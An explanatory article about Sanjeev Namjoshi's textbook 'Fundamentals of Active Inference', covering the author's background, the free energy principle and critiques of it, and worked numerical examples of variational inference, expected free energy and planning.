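# Sanjeev Namjoshi's textbook "Fundamentals of Active Inference"

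## The book, its author and the engineers it is written for

*Fundamentals of Active Inference* is a textbook by Sanjeev V. Namjoshi, a machine-learning engineer with a doctorate in neuroscience. MIT Press published it on 17 March 2026. Active inference is a theory and modelling method in which an agent perceives, learns and acts by reducing the mismatch between its model's predictions and what it observes. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the theory from the early 2000s onwards to explain brains and animal behaviour. The same mathematics also runs as software in simulations and robots. The book's subtitle, *Principles, Algorithms, and Applications of the Free Energy Principle for Engineers*, reflects Namjoshi's focus on this use in software.

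Hunger is a simple example of active inference. In a February 2024 podcast interview, Hidden Layers' *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi*, Namjoshi described a brain that expects blood glucose to stay within a certain range. When glucose falls, the body's signal no longer matches that expectation, and eating corrects the error by raising glucose. In active inference, an agent can reduce such errors through perception, by changing its model to fit the world, or through action, by changing the world to fit its model.

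### What is in it

The hardback has 644 pages, with 213 colour illustrations and another 24 in black and white. Namjoshi's book lists at $195 in the United States, and the e-book at €191.99, which is steep given that he wants to draw newcomers into a small field. (Penguin's Australian catalogue gives Namjoshi's book only 576 pages, probably an estimate from before printing.)

According to the publisher, the book opens with a general statistical framework for the relationship between an artificial agent and its environment, then introduces the machine learning and statistics it requires. It covers both main families of active inference models: continuous models, in which quantities such as temperature vary smoothly, and discrete models, in which the world is in one of a list of states. It also includes extensions of the basic methods, worked examples, simulations and extensive appendices.

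Namjoshi gave a fuller outline in October 2024, soon after he submitted the manuscript, in the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi* (2024). The book starts with background, including predictive coding and variational inference. Predictive coding is a theory that each layer of the brain's cortex predicts the activity of the layer below and receives back only the errors. Variational inference is a family of methods for approximating probabilities that are too hard to compute exactly. The book then explains the core of active inference and the key papers. The third part covers extensions, applications and the history of the ideas.

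The publisher also promises a conversational style "free of proofs, lemmas, and theorems", but Namjoshi told Machine Learning Street Talk that he proves one of the theory's central results in chapter 4. The publisher's phrase seems to describe the layout more than the content, so readers should expect derivations but not numbered theorems.

### From reading notes to textbook

Namjoshi came to active inference indirectly. At the University of Texas at Austin he spent three years on yeast genetics before switching to neuroscience, where he studied proteins involved in memory. He then held two postdoctoral jobs. He describes them on the *Talks and Podcasts* page of his website as modelling how people behave in game-theory tasks and then detecting brain cancer in MRI scans. After moving into industry, he led a project at the consultancy KUNGFU.AI to predict breast-cancer risk from more than 30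 terabytes of mammography data. In December 2023 he joined VERSES, a company that builds AI based on active inference.

The publisher's author note still lists Namjoshi at VERSES, but he has since moved to Noumenal Labs. *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's design principles for machine intelligence. Huembeli, a founding research engineer there, describes the work as combining probabilistic modelling, physics and AI to build robots that adapt to the real world.

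He found active inference in 2018, during the first of the two postdocs, while he was writing a grant application and thinking about leaving academia. Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013) drew him in. He says it inspired him, though he understood none of it. For about three years he read papers to make sense of it, and each led him to another field he did not know. By then he had extensive notes on which results mattered and how they fitted together, and he began to turn them into a book.

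Namjoshi wrote most of the book outside working hours, except during a sabbatical from January to July 2023. From the start of that year, he presented draft chapters and code to the Active Inference Institute, which does research and teaching in the field. In February 2024 he told Hidden Layers that the first draft was due in June and that the book might appear early in 2025. He delivered the manuscript in 2024, but the book came out a year later than he had hoped.

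### Why engineers

Namjoshi complains that the field has no good starting point for newcomers. On Machine Learning Street Talk, he gave the example of a newcomer who looks up Friston's much-cited 2010 paper on the free energy principle and finds differential equations, while another looks up a 2020 paper on discrete models by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues and finds something that looks completely different. Both papers are about active inference, but a newcomer will find little in either about how the two sets of equations relate.

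Researchers elsewhere have had similar trouble. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which applies active inference to how people read data visualisations, calls the framework "notoriously difficult to understand and implement". The paper attributes the difficulty to flexibility, because active inference is closer to a set of rules for building models than to a single model. But it notes that the literature is full of tutorials, and a textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston had been out since 2022, so the gap was narrower than "no good entrance" suggests. Namjoshi wanted a single self-contained account that put engineering ahead of neuroscience.

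He also thinks some of the difficulty is only apparent. He told Hidden Layers that, without the biology and the other borrowed fields, active inference is a simple and elegant mechanism that any machine-learning engineer would recognise. As in training a neural network, the engineer chooses a measure of how badly a model is doing and adjusts the model's numbers to minimise it. The setting is familiar too, since many active inference models are partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which model step-by-step decisions when the state of the world is hidden and only indirect observations are available.

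This is more plausible for the discrete models, which need little more than matrix algebra, than for the continuous ones, in which the agent solves differential equations to track changing quantities. Namjoshi added that the subject is "still complicated".

Namjoshi also wrote the book to recruit people to the field. In 2024 he compared active inference to deep learning in about 2006, when the ideas existed but few people used them. He wanted students, machine-learning engineers and roboticists to scale up active inference, which neuroscientists had not done. The comparison is a hope about the field's future, and the field's small experiments do not yet support it.

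Readers don't need a background in biology, since the publisher says the book builds from first principles and is accessible to people outside neuroscience. Texas A&M University's library catalogue describes it as an introduction for engineers "interested in implementing these models in simulations", which implies some programming. Given the methods, readers would probably also want basic probability, linear algebra and calculus, with differential equations for the continuous half.

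### The basic vocabulary

Suppose an engineer writes a program to monitor a factory machine that is either healthy or faulty. The program cannot observe the machine's condition directly, but a sensor reports whether the vibration is normal or high.

The machine's condition is a *hidden state*: a fact about the world that the agent cannot observe directly and must infer. The sensor reading is an *observation*. The *generative process* is the real mechanism that produces the observations, which here means the bearings, the wear on them and the electronics of the sensor. The program has no access to any of that. What it has is a *generative model*, its own joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations. If *s* stands for the state and *o* for the observation, the model is

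p(o, s) = p(o | s) × p(s)

The first factor, the likelihood, is the probability of each reading if the machine is healthy and if it is faulty. The second, the prior, is the probability the program assigns to a fault before it receives any reading. The model is called "generative" because the program can run it forwards, from an assumed fault to a predicted reading. In perception, the program runs it backwards, from a reading to the probable condition of the machine.

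The model may not match the process. If the sensor works loose, a healthy machine may start to give high readings, and a program whose model does not allow for this will report faults that do not exist. On a real factory floor the machine is the process, so the engineer writes only the model. In a simulation the engineer has to write both. Namjoshi describes the code as a loop in which the process produces an observation, the agent infers the state and chooses an action, and the action feeds back into the process.

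A *policy* is a sequence of actions that the agent might take, such as "inspect, then repair". The word is a trap for engineers who know reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Namjoshi suggests "plan" as a less confusing name. The documentation of pymdp, a Python package for active inference, treats the policy as one more unknown inside the generative model. For two time steps and a policy π whose first action is u₁, the model becomes

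p(o₁, o₂, s₁, s₂, π) = p(π) × p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, u₁) × p(o₁ | s₁) × p(o₂ | s₂)

In the example, the new factor p(π) is how plausible each plan is at the start, and p(s₂ | s₁, u₁) describes how the machine's condition changes, such as how often a healthy machine breaks down if the program leaves it alone or how often a repair works. An engineer who can fill in these numbers has specified most of the agent. The agent also needs preferences, such as favoring normal readings, to choose between plans.

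### The free energy principle and the charge of circularity

Everything described so far is part of active inference, and an engineer could use it without holding any view about living things in general. The free energy principle is the much broader claim that any system that persists in its characteristic states can be described as minimizing variational free energy. Namjoshi treats active inference as the application of this principle to agents that perceive and act. The early papers, from around 2006, presented the two together, and researchers began using the terms separately from about 2010.

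The argument for the principle is roughly that a system that survives keeps returning to a limited set of states, as a human body stays within a few degrees of 37°C. In those states, the system mostly receives observations that are probable under its model. Its *surprise*, which information theory defines as the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, −log p(o), is therefore low. Surprise is usually too hard to compute, but variational free energy can be computed and is never lower than surprise, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low. Systems that persist therefore behave as if they were minimizing free energy.

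Namjoshi told Hidden Layers that if living things did not minimize free energy, "they would be dead". This makes critics suspicious, because if every system that persists counts as minimizing free energy, no observation of a persisting system could count against the principle.

Namjoshi illustrates the worry with an example from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Four chemical compounds form a loop: A turns into B, B into C, C into D, and D back into A. The loop works only while the compounds stay close together, and it supplies the material for a wall that keeps them there. If the wall starts to break, raw materials enter from outside and rebuild it. The chemistry already explains why this system lasts. One can also describe the system as minimizing free energy, but that description assumes the wall exists and does not predict that one will form.

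In *The Math is not the Territory* (2021), the philosopher Mel Andrews agreed that nobody can falsify the principle, but argued that asking anyone to do so is a category mistake. On this view, the principle is a formal structure, like a piece of mathematics, that scientists interpret and apply to particular systems, and only the resulting models can be right or wrong.

Namjoshi's position is close to this, although he was not answering Andrews by name. He conceded to Machine Learning Street Talk that there is "a bit of a tautology" in the principle, and several times in the book he calls it a priori, meaning that it does not depend on observation. He judges models by their usefulness. If a system behaves as a model predicts, he considers the model good enough for practical purposes and leaves open what the system "really is in itself".

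I think this defence is reasonable, but a principle that no evidence can count against cannot be evidence for anything either, so a monitoring program that uses active inference can only be justified by the faults it catches. The defence also doesn't cover everything Namjoshi has said. In the February 2024 interview he described the theory as "literally saying that the brain is calculating that quantity". That is an empirical claim about neurons that could be false, and he acknowledged in the same interview that neuroscience has not fully accepted this view of the brain.

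Other critics object to the principle's scope. Vicente Raja, the primary author of the paper *The Markov Blanket Trick*, disputes that the principle is as general as its proponents say. The podcast Active Inference Insights devoted an episode to the paper, and Friston and several others published replies. Kathryn Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that the framework is inadequate for explaining living organisms. The mathematics is not entirely settled either, and if the principle is a priori, its standing depends on its derivations. The Active Inference Institute's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes a project by Daniel Friedman to record which of the principle's claims a computer can check in the proof language Lean and which remain open.

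Namjoshi said in 2024 that he had left Markov blankets out of the first book to keep it simple. A Markov blanket is the set of sensory and active states that separates a system from its surroundings. Once those states are known, the inside and the outside are statistically independent. He is still writing a second volume, which will cover the topic as part of Bayesian mechanics, the physics-based theory that grew out of the free energy principle. In that volume he plans to connect free energy in the statistical sense with free energy in physics. He calls Bayesian mechanics very theoretical and still under development, and says that most physicists would not yet know it exists.

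## Inferring a hidden state: Bayes' rule and variational free energy

Suppose the factory machine is faulty on one day in ten, and the program receives an alarm when the vibration is high. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is healthy, since healthy machines sometimes vibrate strongly too. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Namjoshi's book.) If the alarm sounds, how likely is a fault?

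The probability of a fault together with an alarm is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The probability of a healthy machine together with an alarm is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Alarms therefore occur with a total probability of 0.27, and Bayes' rule divides the faulty share by that total:

p(fault | alarm) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

The probability is this low, even though the alarm catches 90% of faults, because healthy days are so common that false alarms outnumber true ones by two to one. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives a more extreme medical example. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 95% of cases but also flags 15% of healthy people, a person who tests positive has only a 6% chance of having the disease.

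The total of 0.27 also gives the surprise of the alarm, −ln 0.27 = 1.309. Surprise depends only on the model and the observation, so it stays at 1.309 whatever the program concludes about the fault.

### Why exact inference breaks down

The total is easy to compute here because it is a sum of only two terms. If one alarm covered 30 machines, the sum would have 2³⁰ terms, or just over a billion, one for each combination of healthy and faulty machines. In De Vries's example, a model has 80 unknown parameters that can each take ten values, so the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. For continuous quantities such as temperature, the sum becomes an integral, which may have no exact formula (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017, *The free energy principle for action and perception*).

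Some large models don't have this problem. If each of the 30 machines had its own alarm and broke down independently, the program could apply Bayes' rule 30 times, once for each machine. The problem arises when many unknowns share the same evidence, as they usually do in perception.

Namjoshi's way round it, as he explained to Machine Learning Street Talk, is to turn the problem into an optimisation. The program starts with a trial belief *q(s)*, which gives a probability to each hidden state, and adjusts it to lower a score. That score is variational free energy:

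F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

E_q is an average over the states, weighted by the trial belief. The program can evaluate everything inside the brackets because it sets *q* and the engineer specified the generative model, *p(o, s)*.

To see how F relates to surprise, write the joint probability as p(s | o) × p(o), the exact Bayesian answer times the probability of the observation. The second factor does not depend on the state, so it comes out of the average:

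F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The last term is surprise. The average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *q* from the exact answer, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so F can never fall below surprise. This is the result that Namjoshi proves in chapter 4, using Jensen's inequality. (For logarithms, the inequality means that the average of the logs never exceeds the log of the average.)

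Since surprise is fixed once the alarm has sounded, any change to *q* that lowers F must bring *q* closer to the exact answer. The program can lower F without computing that answer or the troublesome total.

If the program ignores the alarm and leaves its belief in a fault at 0.1, then

F = 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.09) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.18) = 1.459

If it moves its belief to 1/3, then

F = 1/3 × ln(0.333 / 0.09) + 2/3 × ln(0.667 / 0.18) = 1.309

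which equals the surprise. The difference of 0.150 is the divergence of the old belief from the correct one.

### Complexity and accuracy

The joint probability also factors as p(o | s) × p(s), which gives another way to read the same number:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

The first average is *complexity*, the divergence of the belief from the prior. The second is *accuracy*, which is high when the states that are probable under the belief make the observation probable. F is complexity minus accuracy.

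| Belief in a fault | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the prior) | 0 | −1.459 | 1.459 |
| 1/3 (exact answer) | 0.201 | −1.108 | 1.309 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | −0.857 | 1.368 |
| 1 | 2.303 | −0.105 | 2.408 |

A fault is the best explanation of an alarm, so accuracy keeps improving as the probability assigned to a fault rises to 1. Above 1/3, though, complexity grows faster than accuracy improves. Regularisation in machine learning works similarly, using a penalty to stop a model from fitting its data too closely.

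With only two states, computing F takes as much work as applying Bayes' rule. Using F saves work in large models, where the engineer restricts *q* to a simple form. In de Vries's example, treating the 80 parameters as independent reduces the numbers needed to describe the belief from about 10⁸⁰ to 720. Computing the average also becomes manageable if each part of the model involves only a few parameters.

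But the simple form may not contain the exact answer. Suppose two pumps share an alarm. When it sounds, evidence that one pump is healthy should make a fault in the other more probable. A belief that treats the pumps as independent cannot represent that link, so the lowest F the program can reach is still above surprise.

De Vries regards this remaining gap as a cost of inference, and argues that a cruder model with good inference can be more useful than a better model with poor inference. That is sensible advice for designing a robot, but the divergence only measures error in the belief, so the engineer still has to check processor time and battery drain separately.

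The terminology can also be confusing. Machine-learning papers usually maximise −F, which they call the "evidence lower bound". Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, uses F for the negative of free energy, so he maximises F where others minimise it. Namjoshi advises readers who know free energy from physics to set that meaning aside and treat F purely as a loss function. The same loss can also be used to fit other unknowns, such as how often the alarm sounds on a healthy machine.

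### Continuous states and prediction errors

Now suppose the program tracks the machine's temperature. It predicts 60°C and the sensor reads 64°C. Both values are uncertain, each with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2°C).

The belief *q* could in principle be any curve over temperatures. Buckley and colleagues use a common simplification, the Laplace approximation, which assumes a narrow bell curve. The program then only has to find its centre, *μ*. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance divided by twice the variance, plus a constant, so

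F = (64 − μ)² / 8 + (μ − 60)² / 8 + constant

The two distances are *prediction errors*. The sensory error, 64 − μ, is the difference between the reading and the estimate. The prior error, μ − 60, is the difference between the estimate and what the program expected. Differentiating F with respect to μ gives the slope, and gradient descent moves the estimate against it. With a step size of 1, the rule is

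new μ = μ + (64 − μ)/4 − (μ − 60)/4

At 60 the sensory error is 4 and the prior error is 0, so the estimate rises by 1 to 61. At 61 the errors are 3 and 1, so it rises by half a degree to 61.5, and the next step takes it to 61.75. Each step halves the remaining distance to 62, where the two errors are equal and their effects cancel. In this simple model, 62 is also the centre of the exact Bayesian posterior.

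The variances act as weights, because the rule divides each error by its variance. The estimate would settle at 63.2 with a better sensor (variance 1) and at 60.8 with a poor one (variance 16). The literature often uses *precision*, which is one divided by the variance, so a more precise source counts for more.

More precise sensors also make the slope steeper, so a step size that worked before may fail. With a sensor variance of 0.5 and the same step size, the estimate would jump from 60 to 68, then to 58, then to 70.5, and never settle.

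The same rule works when the reading is not simply the state plus noise. In Bogacz's example, an animal judges the size of a piece of food from the light the food reflects, which grows with the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3, but the light reading is 2, which on its own would suggest a size of about 1.4. With both variances at 1, the estimate settles near 1.6, the peak of the exact posterior.

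However, it finds only the peak. The exact answer in Bogacz's example is not a bell curve, and one number cannot describe its shape. This could matter in a factory where a machine runs at 60°C with its fan on and 90°C with its fan off. If the fan's state is unknown, a single narrow bell curve will leave out one of the two temperatures.

Namjoshi discusses two extensions of this scheme. *Generalized filtering* tracks a changing state by estimating its velocity and acceleration along with its value, and also learns the model's parameters. *Predictive coding* stacks many such estimators, and each layer's estimate replaces the fixed 60 in the layer below.

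Generalized filtering is probably the harder of the two for engineers to learn. Grimbergen's master's thesis in control engineering, *The State Space Formulation of Active Inference* (2019), devotes a chapter to these extra velocities and accelerations because readers commonly fail to understand them from the scientific literature. Predictive coding appeals to neuroscientists because Bogacz shows that simple neuron-like units can compute the errors from the signals that reach them directly. This makes predictive coding a possible account of the cortex but does not show that the cortex works this way.

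### Action as a reflex

So far the program has only changed its estimate. This lowered F from 2 to 1, leaving out the constant. No other estimate can lower it further, because the rest is the surprise of a reading of 64 when the model predicts 60. To reduce that surprise, the program has to change the reading.

Suppose the program controls a fan, and each unit of cooling lowers the reading by one degree. It can apply gradient descent to the cooling as well. With the estimate at 62, the sensory error is 2, and dividing that by the variance of 4 gives half a unit of extra cooling. The reading drops to 63.5, the estimate settles at 61.75, and the program adds a little more cooling. The reading and the estimate both gradually fall to 60, where both errors are zero.

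Buckley and colleagues simulated an agent that behaves like this. It starts where the temperature is 20 and "expects" a temperature of 4. While it cannot move, its estimate settles between the two. Once it can move, it goes to a colder place, and both the reading and the estimate reach 4.

Namjoshi's blood-glucose example has the same structure, with eating in place of cooling. He told Hidden Layers that the body is part of the outside world from the brain's point of view.

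The word "expects" has two meanings here. In the monitoring program, 60 was a forecast of the machine's temperature, but with the fan it is also a target. If the machine is at 64, an estimate of 62 is wrong, and the error is toward the target. An engineer who needs an accurate temperature log as well as a controller should not use this estimate for both.

Engineers have built devices that hold a quantity at a target for a long time, and Namjoshi himself compares the idea to a thermostat and a PID controller. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The controller adds up three responses to the error *e*, the target minus the reading:

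control = k_p × e + k_i × (accumulated e) + k_d × (rate of change of e)

The constants, or gains, set the strength of each response. *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) shows that active inference can reproduce this formula. The fan is already an integral controller, since its cooling keeps building up for as long as the error lasts. Adding errors in the temperature's velocity and acceleration supplies the proportional and derivative terms, and the three gains are the precisions of the three kinds of reading.

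The match requires strong assumptions. Baltieri and Buckley use a linear model and make the prior so strong that the estimate stays at the target regardless of the sensor reading. Perception then plays almost no role, leaving an ordinary controller. So the result shows that PID control is a special case of active inference, but not that active inference controls anything better.

It does suggest a way to tune the gains, which is often done by trial and error. The controller can instead learn its precisions by minimizing free energy. In Baltieri and Buckley's simulated cruise control, this made a car recover faster from disturbances such as wind but made it more sensitive to sensor noise.

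All of these controllers act by reflex. The fan's rule uses the current reading, the current estimate and a built-in assumption about how cooling affects the reading. It doesn't compare possible futures. If the only way to cool the machine were to stop and clean a clogged pump, and stopping it made the machine hotter for ten minutes, the rule would keep the pump running.

This limit is easy to miss in the glucose example. A reflex could explain how the body releases stored sugar when glucose falls, but buying and cooking food takes a sequence of steps, most of which do nothing for blood glucose at the time. Namjoshi separates *homeostatic* control, which corrects a deviation, from *allostatic* control, which prepares for one before it happens. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that the early continuous models treated action as a reflex, and that a big reason researchers turned to discrete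 models was that they wanted to model planning. He sees no reason in principle why continuous models could not plan, but says researchers have done much less work on it.

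## Choosing actions: expected free energy and planning

A program deciding whether to stop a hot machine and clean its pump must compare the likely results of stopping it and of leaving it running. Discrete models made this kind of planning easier. Namjoshi told Machine Learning Street Talk that the field switched to them between 2013 and 2015, after about ten years of work mainly on continuous models. He names the 2015 paper *Active inference and epistemic value* as one of the first to adopt this approach formally.

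Another reason to switch to discrete states is that a planner has to average over everything that might happen under each plan, and a sum over a few states is easier to compute than an integral over every possible temperature.

The drawback is that the engineer has to choose the categories. A program with only the categories "normal" and "hot" treats 61°C and 69°C as the same if both count as normal. Namjoshi mentions hybrid models, which sort continuous readings into categories, as a useful compromise for some problems.

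### The model and the loop

The discrete version of active inference is a POMDP. The engineer fills in four tables of numbers, which the literature labels A to D.

| Part | What it contains | In the machine example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (A) | The probability of each observation in each state | An alarm has probability 0.9 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is healthy |
| Transitions (B) | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | A repair fixes a faulty machine 95% of the time |
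| Preferences (C) | A probability distribution over observations, with higher values for better ones | "No downtime" has probability 0.6 and "downtime" 0.4 |
| Initial beliefs (D) | The probability of each state at the start | A fault has probability 0.1 |

In this model, observations depend on the state and not directly on the action. So if an inspection gives better information than the alarm, the state must include both whether the machine is faulty and whether it is stopped for inspection.

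Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025), in *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time*, set out the loop that the agent runs. At each time step it receives an observation and updates its belief with Bayes' rule. The prior for this update is the previous belief, adjusted for the changes that the last action was likely to cause. The agent then runs the model forwards under every policy and gives each one a score, G. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

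p(π) = exp(−G(π)) / (the sum of exp(−G) over all policies)

A policy with a lower G is therefore more likely. The agent draws one policy at random with these probabilities and carries out only its first action. It then discards the rest of the policy and starts again with the next observation.

If the engineer doesn't know the probabilities in the tables, the agent can learn them by counting. Suppose that after an alarm, the agent assigns a probability of 1/3 to a fault. It adds 1/3 to its count of alarms from faulty machines and 2/3 to its count of alarms from healthy ones, then recalculates the probabilities from the counts. This approximates the exact Bayesian update, which is more complicated.

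### Scoring a policy

G is the *expected free energy* of a policy. Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that has already arrived, whereas G scores a plan by averaging over observations that have not. In words, it is

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

and in symbols

G(π) = −E[KL(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))] − E[ln p_C(o)]

Both averages are over the observations the agent predicts under the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far an observation would move the agent's belief about the state. The distribution p_C contains the preferences. Some versions of G add a term for *novelty*, which is how much the agent would learn about the numbers in its tables by following the policy.

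Suppose the alarm has sounded and the program's belief in a fault is 1/3. It can inspect the machine, which reveals its condition but causes downtime, or it can wait, which reveals nothing and causes none. The preferences concern only downtime. (As before, the numbers are illustrative and not from the book.)

The program's uncertainty before the inspection is

−(1/3 × ln 1/3 + 2/3 × ln 2/3) = 0.637

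An inspection would reduce this uncertainty to zero, so its information gain is 0.637. The choice then depends on how strongly the engineer has set the program to prefer no downtime.

| Preferred probability of "no downtime" | G for inspecting | G for waiting | Probability of inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.637 − ln 0.4 = 0.280 | −ln 0.6 = 0.511 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | −0.637 − ln 0.1 = 1.666 | −ln 0.9 = 0.105 | 0.17 |

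The program explores without needing a separate rule for exploration, and it is more likely to explore when there is more to learn. Before the alarm, when its belief in a fault was 0.1, an inspection would have gained only 0.325, and with the 0.6 preference the program would have inspected with probability 0.48. The alarm makes an inspection more worthwhile because it leaves the program less certain.

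But the engineer still decides how much the system explores. The two policies score equally when the preferred probability of "no downtime" is about 0.65, and the theory doesn't determine whether a factory should use 0.6 or 0.9. Choosing that value amounts to deciding how much downtime to accept in exchange for information.

Random sampling also means that, with the 0.6 preference, the program would choose an immediate second inspection with probability 0.4, even though that inspection would reveal nothing new. An engineer can avoid this by always taking the policy with the lowest G, or by multiplying G by a large constant before the softmax.

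Expected free energy can also be written as

G = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the divergence of the predicted observations from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observation would remain if the agent knew the state. The two forms are equal if observations depend on the policy only through the state, and if the agent's imagined updates follow Bayes' rule exactly.

In the example, suppose a gauge always shows "healthy" or "faulty", but the reading is a coin toss unless the program inspects, and the program has no preference between the two readings. With the 0.6 preference, inspecting has a risk of 0.973 and no ambiguity. Waiting has a lower risk, 0.511, but an ambiguity of 0.693. Both totals are 0.693 higher than in the table because each preference is now split evenly between two possible readings, so the difference between the policies and the probability of inspecting stay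 the same.

### Preferences and rewards

Namjoshi's book compares active inference with reinforcement learning around pages 394 to 396. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, and the agent looks for behaviour that maximises its expected total reward.

Preferences play much the same role as rewards. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) note in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* that a preference distribution can be understood as an exponentiated reward, so a log preference is a reward plus a constant. Namjoshi told Hidden Layers that active inference has no cost functions "per se", only a distribution that the agent aims to end up in. He also said that, under certain assumptions, active inference is compatible with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics.

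De Vries sees two advantages over reinforcement learning. First, a single objective covers both exploring and pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning can also explore, he says, but designers often add this as a separate component. Second, preferences are part of the agent's model, and the agent can learn them from experience, so there is no separate reward to design.

The second advantage is less convincing. Changing one preference from 0.6 to 0.9 turned a program that usually inspects into one that usually waits. The same kind of sensitivity makes rewards hard to design. If the agent learns its preferences instead, the engineer has to make sure it learns the right ones.

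A clearer difference is that active inference values information for its own sake. A reward-maximising planner with the same POMDP would also inspect the machine if the result could lead to a repair worth more than the downtime. If no repair were possible, the planner would never inspect it, while the active inference program would still do so with probability 0.56. This could help a robot in an unfamiliar building, where nobody can list in advance what will be worth knowing, but in a factory it could mean stopping a machine to learn something nobody can use.

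### The dispute over where G comes from

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that expected free energy, unlike variational free energy, has no single definition from which its other forms follow. They compare four formulas from the literature, including the two above, and look for one that could serve as the definition.

If they start from risk plus ambiguity, with risk measured over observations, they can recover the other three formulas, two of them only as upper bounds. But they found no rigorous justification for that starting point. The alternative is to measure risk over states, such as how far the machine's predicted condition is from the preferred one. This version is justified by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states, but it leads to only one of the other formulas.

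Connecting all four also restricts the preferences an engineer can choose, because some mix of states must be able to produce the preferred observations. Suppose the engineer wants the alarm to sound only 10% of the time, but even a machine that is always healthy sets it off 20% of the time. The preferred probability of a fault would then have to be −1/7, which is impossible.

In a revised version of their paper, Champion and colleagues accept that engineers can still build working agents. The conflict arises only when an agent needs preferences over both states and observations. They also discuss a reply from Friston and his colleagues, who start from physics and find conditions under which all the formulas agree. Those conditions require almost no randomness in what the agent senses, so they don't cover an alarm that sometimes sounds on a healthy machine.

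Nuijten and colleagues give the best reply to Champion so far, although they did not write it as one. They keep ordinary variational free energy and change the generative model by adding "epistemic priors", which make some futures more probable in advance. One prior favours plans that keep many future states open, another favours states that produce clear observations, and a third favours observations from which the agent can learn about its model. Minimising variational free energy in this enlarged model minimises the sum of the plans' average G and a complexity term.

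This shows that planning with G is consistent with minimising variational free energy, but not that an agent must plan this way. The researchers chose the priors to produce G, and different priors would produce a different score. Unusually, these priors also depend on the beliefs that the agent is still working out. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to more kinds of unknown parameter, and adds that proper planning needs a further correction to the objective.

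In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), Friston and his colleagues instead justify G as a combination of Bayesian decision theory, for choosing good outcomes, and optimal experimental design, for choosing informative observations. Both are well established, but that alone does not explain why an agent should add the two objectives with equal weight. In practice, an engineer would want to know whether agents that use G perform well.

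### Planning further ahead

The number of policies grows exponentially with the planning horizon. A program with three actions (wait, inspect and repair) has 3 × 3 = 9 policies for two steps, 243 for five and about 3.5 billion for 20. Scoring them all soon becomes impractical, so larger planners search selectively. *Monte Carlo tree search*, for example, mostly explores action sequences that have scored well so far, but still tries some less-explored ones.

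Scoring only fixed sequences also undervalues information. "Inspect, then repair" has a two-in-three chance of repairing a healthy machine, and "inspect, then wait" has a one-in-three chance of leaving a faulty one alone. The sensible plan is to inspect, then repair only if there is a fault, but no fixed sequence can express that. The program will plan again after an inspection, but it may never choose to inspect because it scores only fixed sequences. *Sophisticated inference*, a method Friston and colleagues published in 2021, deals with this by working out what the agent would believe and do after each possible observation.

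Nuijten and colleagues first tested their planner against both methods in a T-shaped maze, with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere that reveals which arm. Over 200 episodes, all three methods visited the cue and found the reward every time. Two versions without the epistemic priors never visited the cue and succeeded 48% and 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

The second maze made some moves unreliable and offered a safe exit worth 0.33, compared with 1 for reaching the right goal. Standard planning over fixed sequences visited the cue in 66% of episodes and reached the right goal in 61%. Sophisticated inference reached the goal in 94% of episodes, and the new planner reached it in all 200 episodes.

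The third task, DoorKey, was larger. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 35 moves, while seeing only the nine squares around it. The new planner succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes. A version without epistemic priors, which only corrected for over-optimism about chance events, succeeded just as often and needed fewer moves on average (27 against 31). The agent came across the key and door as it moved around, so a drive to seek information didn't raise the success rate.

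These results support the idea that G helps when an agent has to take extra steps to get information. They don't show how active inference compares with reinforcement learning, because every method tested was a planner that used a model of the environment.

### The bet against deep learning

In 2024 Namjoshi told Hidden Layers he would bet that, in the long term, active inference will be far more efficient than deep learning, with lower costs and less computing. He said it was "not there yet". He suggested, calling it speculation, that because a generative model learns how causes produce data, it should need fewer examples than a network that only recognises patterns.

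That contrast was too simple. Later in the interview, the host, Ron Green, brought up Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which is both a deep network and a generative model. Namjoshi also noted that the earliest attempts to scale up active inference used deep networks to learn the model's parameters, so the two methods can be used together.

Later evidence has not settled the bet. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference agents often perform about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that active inference needs less computation. The paper adds that most practical agents still rely on a model of the world, and often on explicit planning, which takes computing power every time the agent acts.

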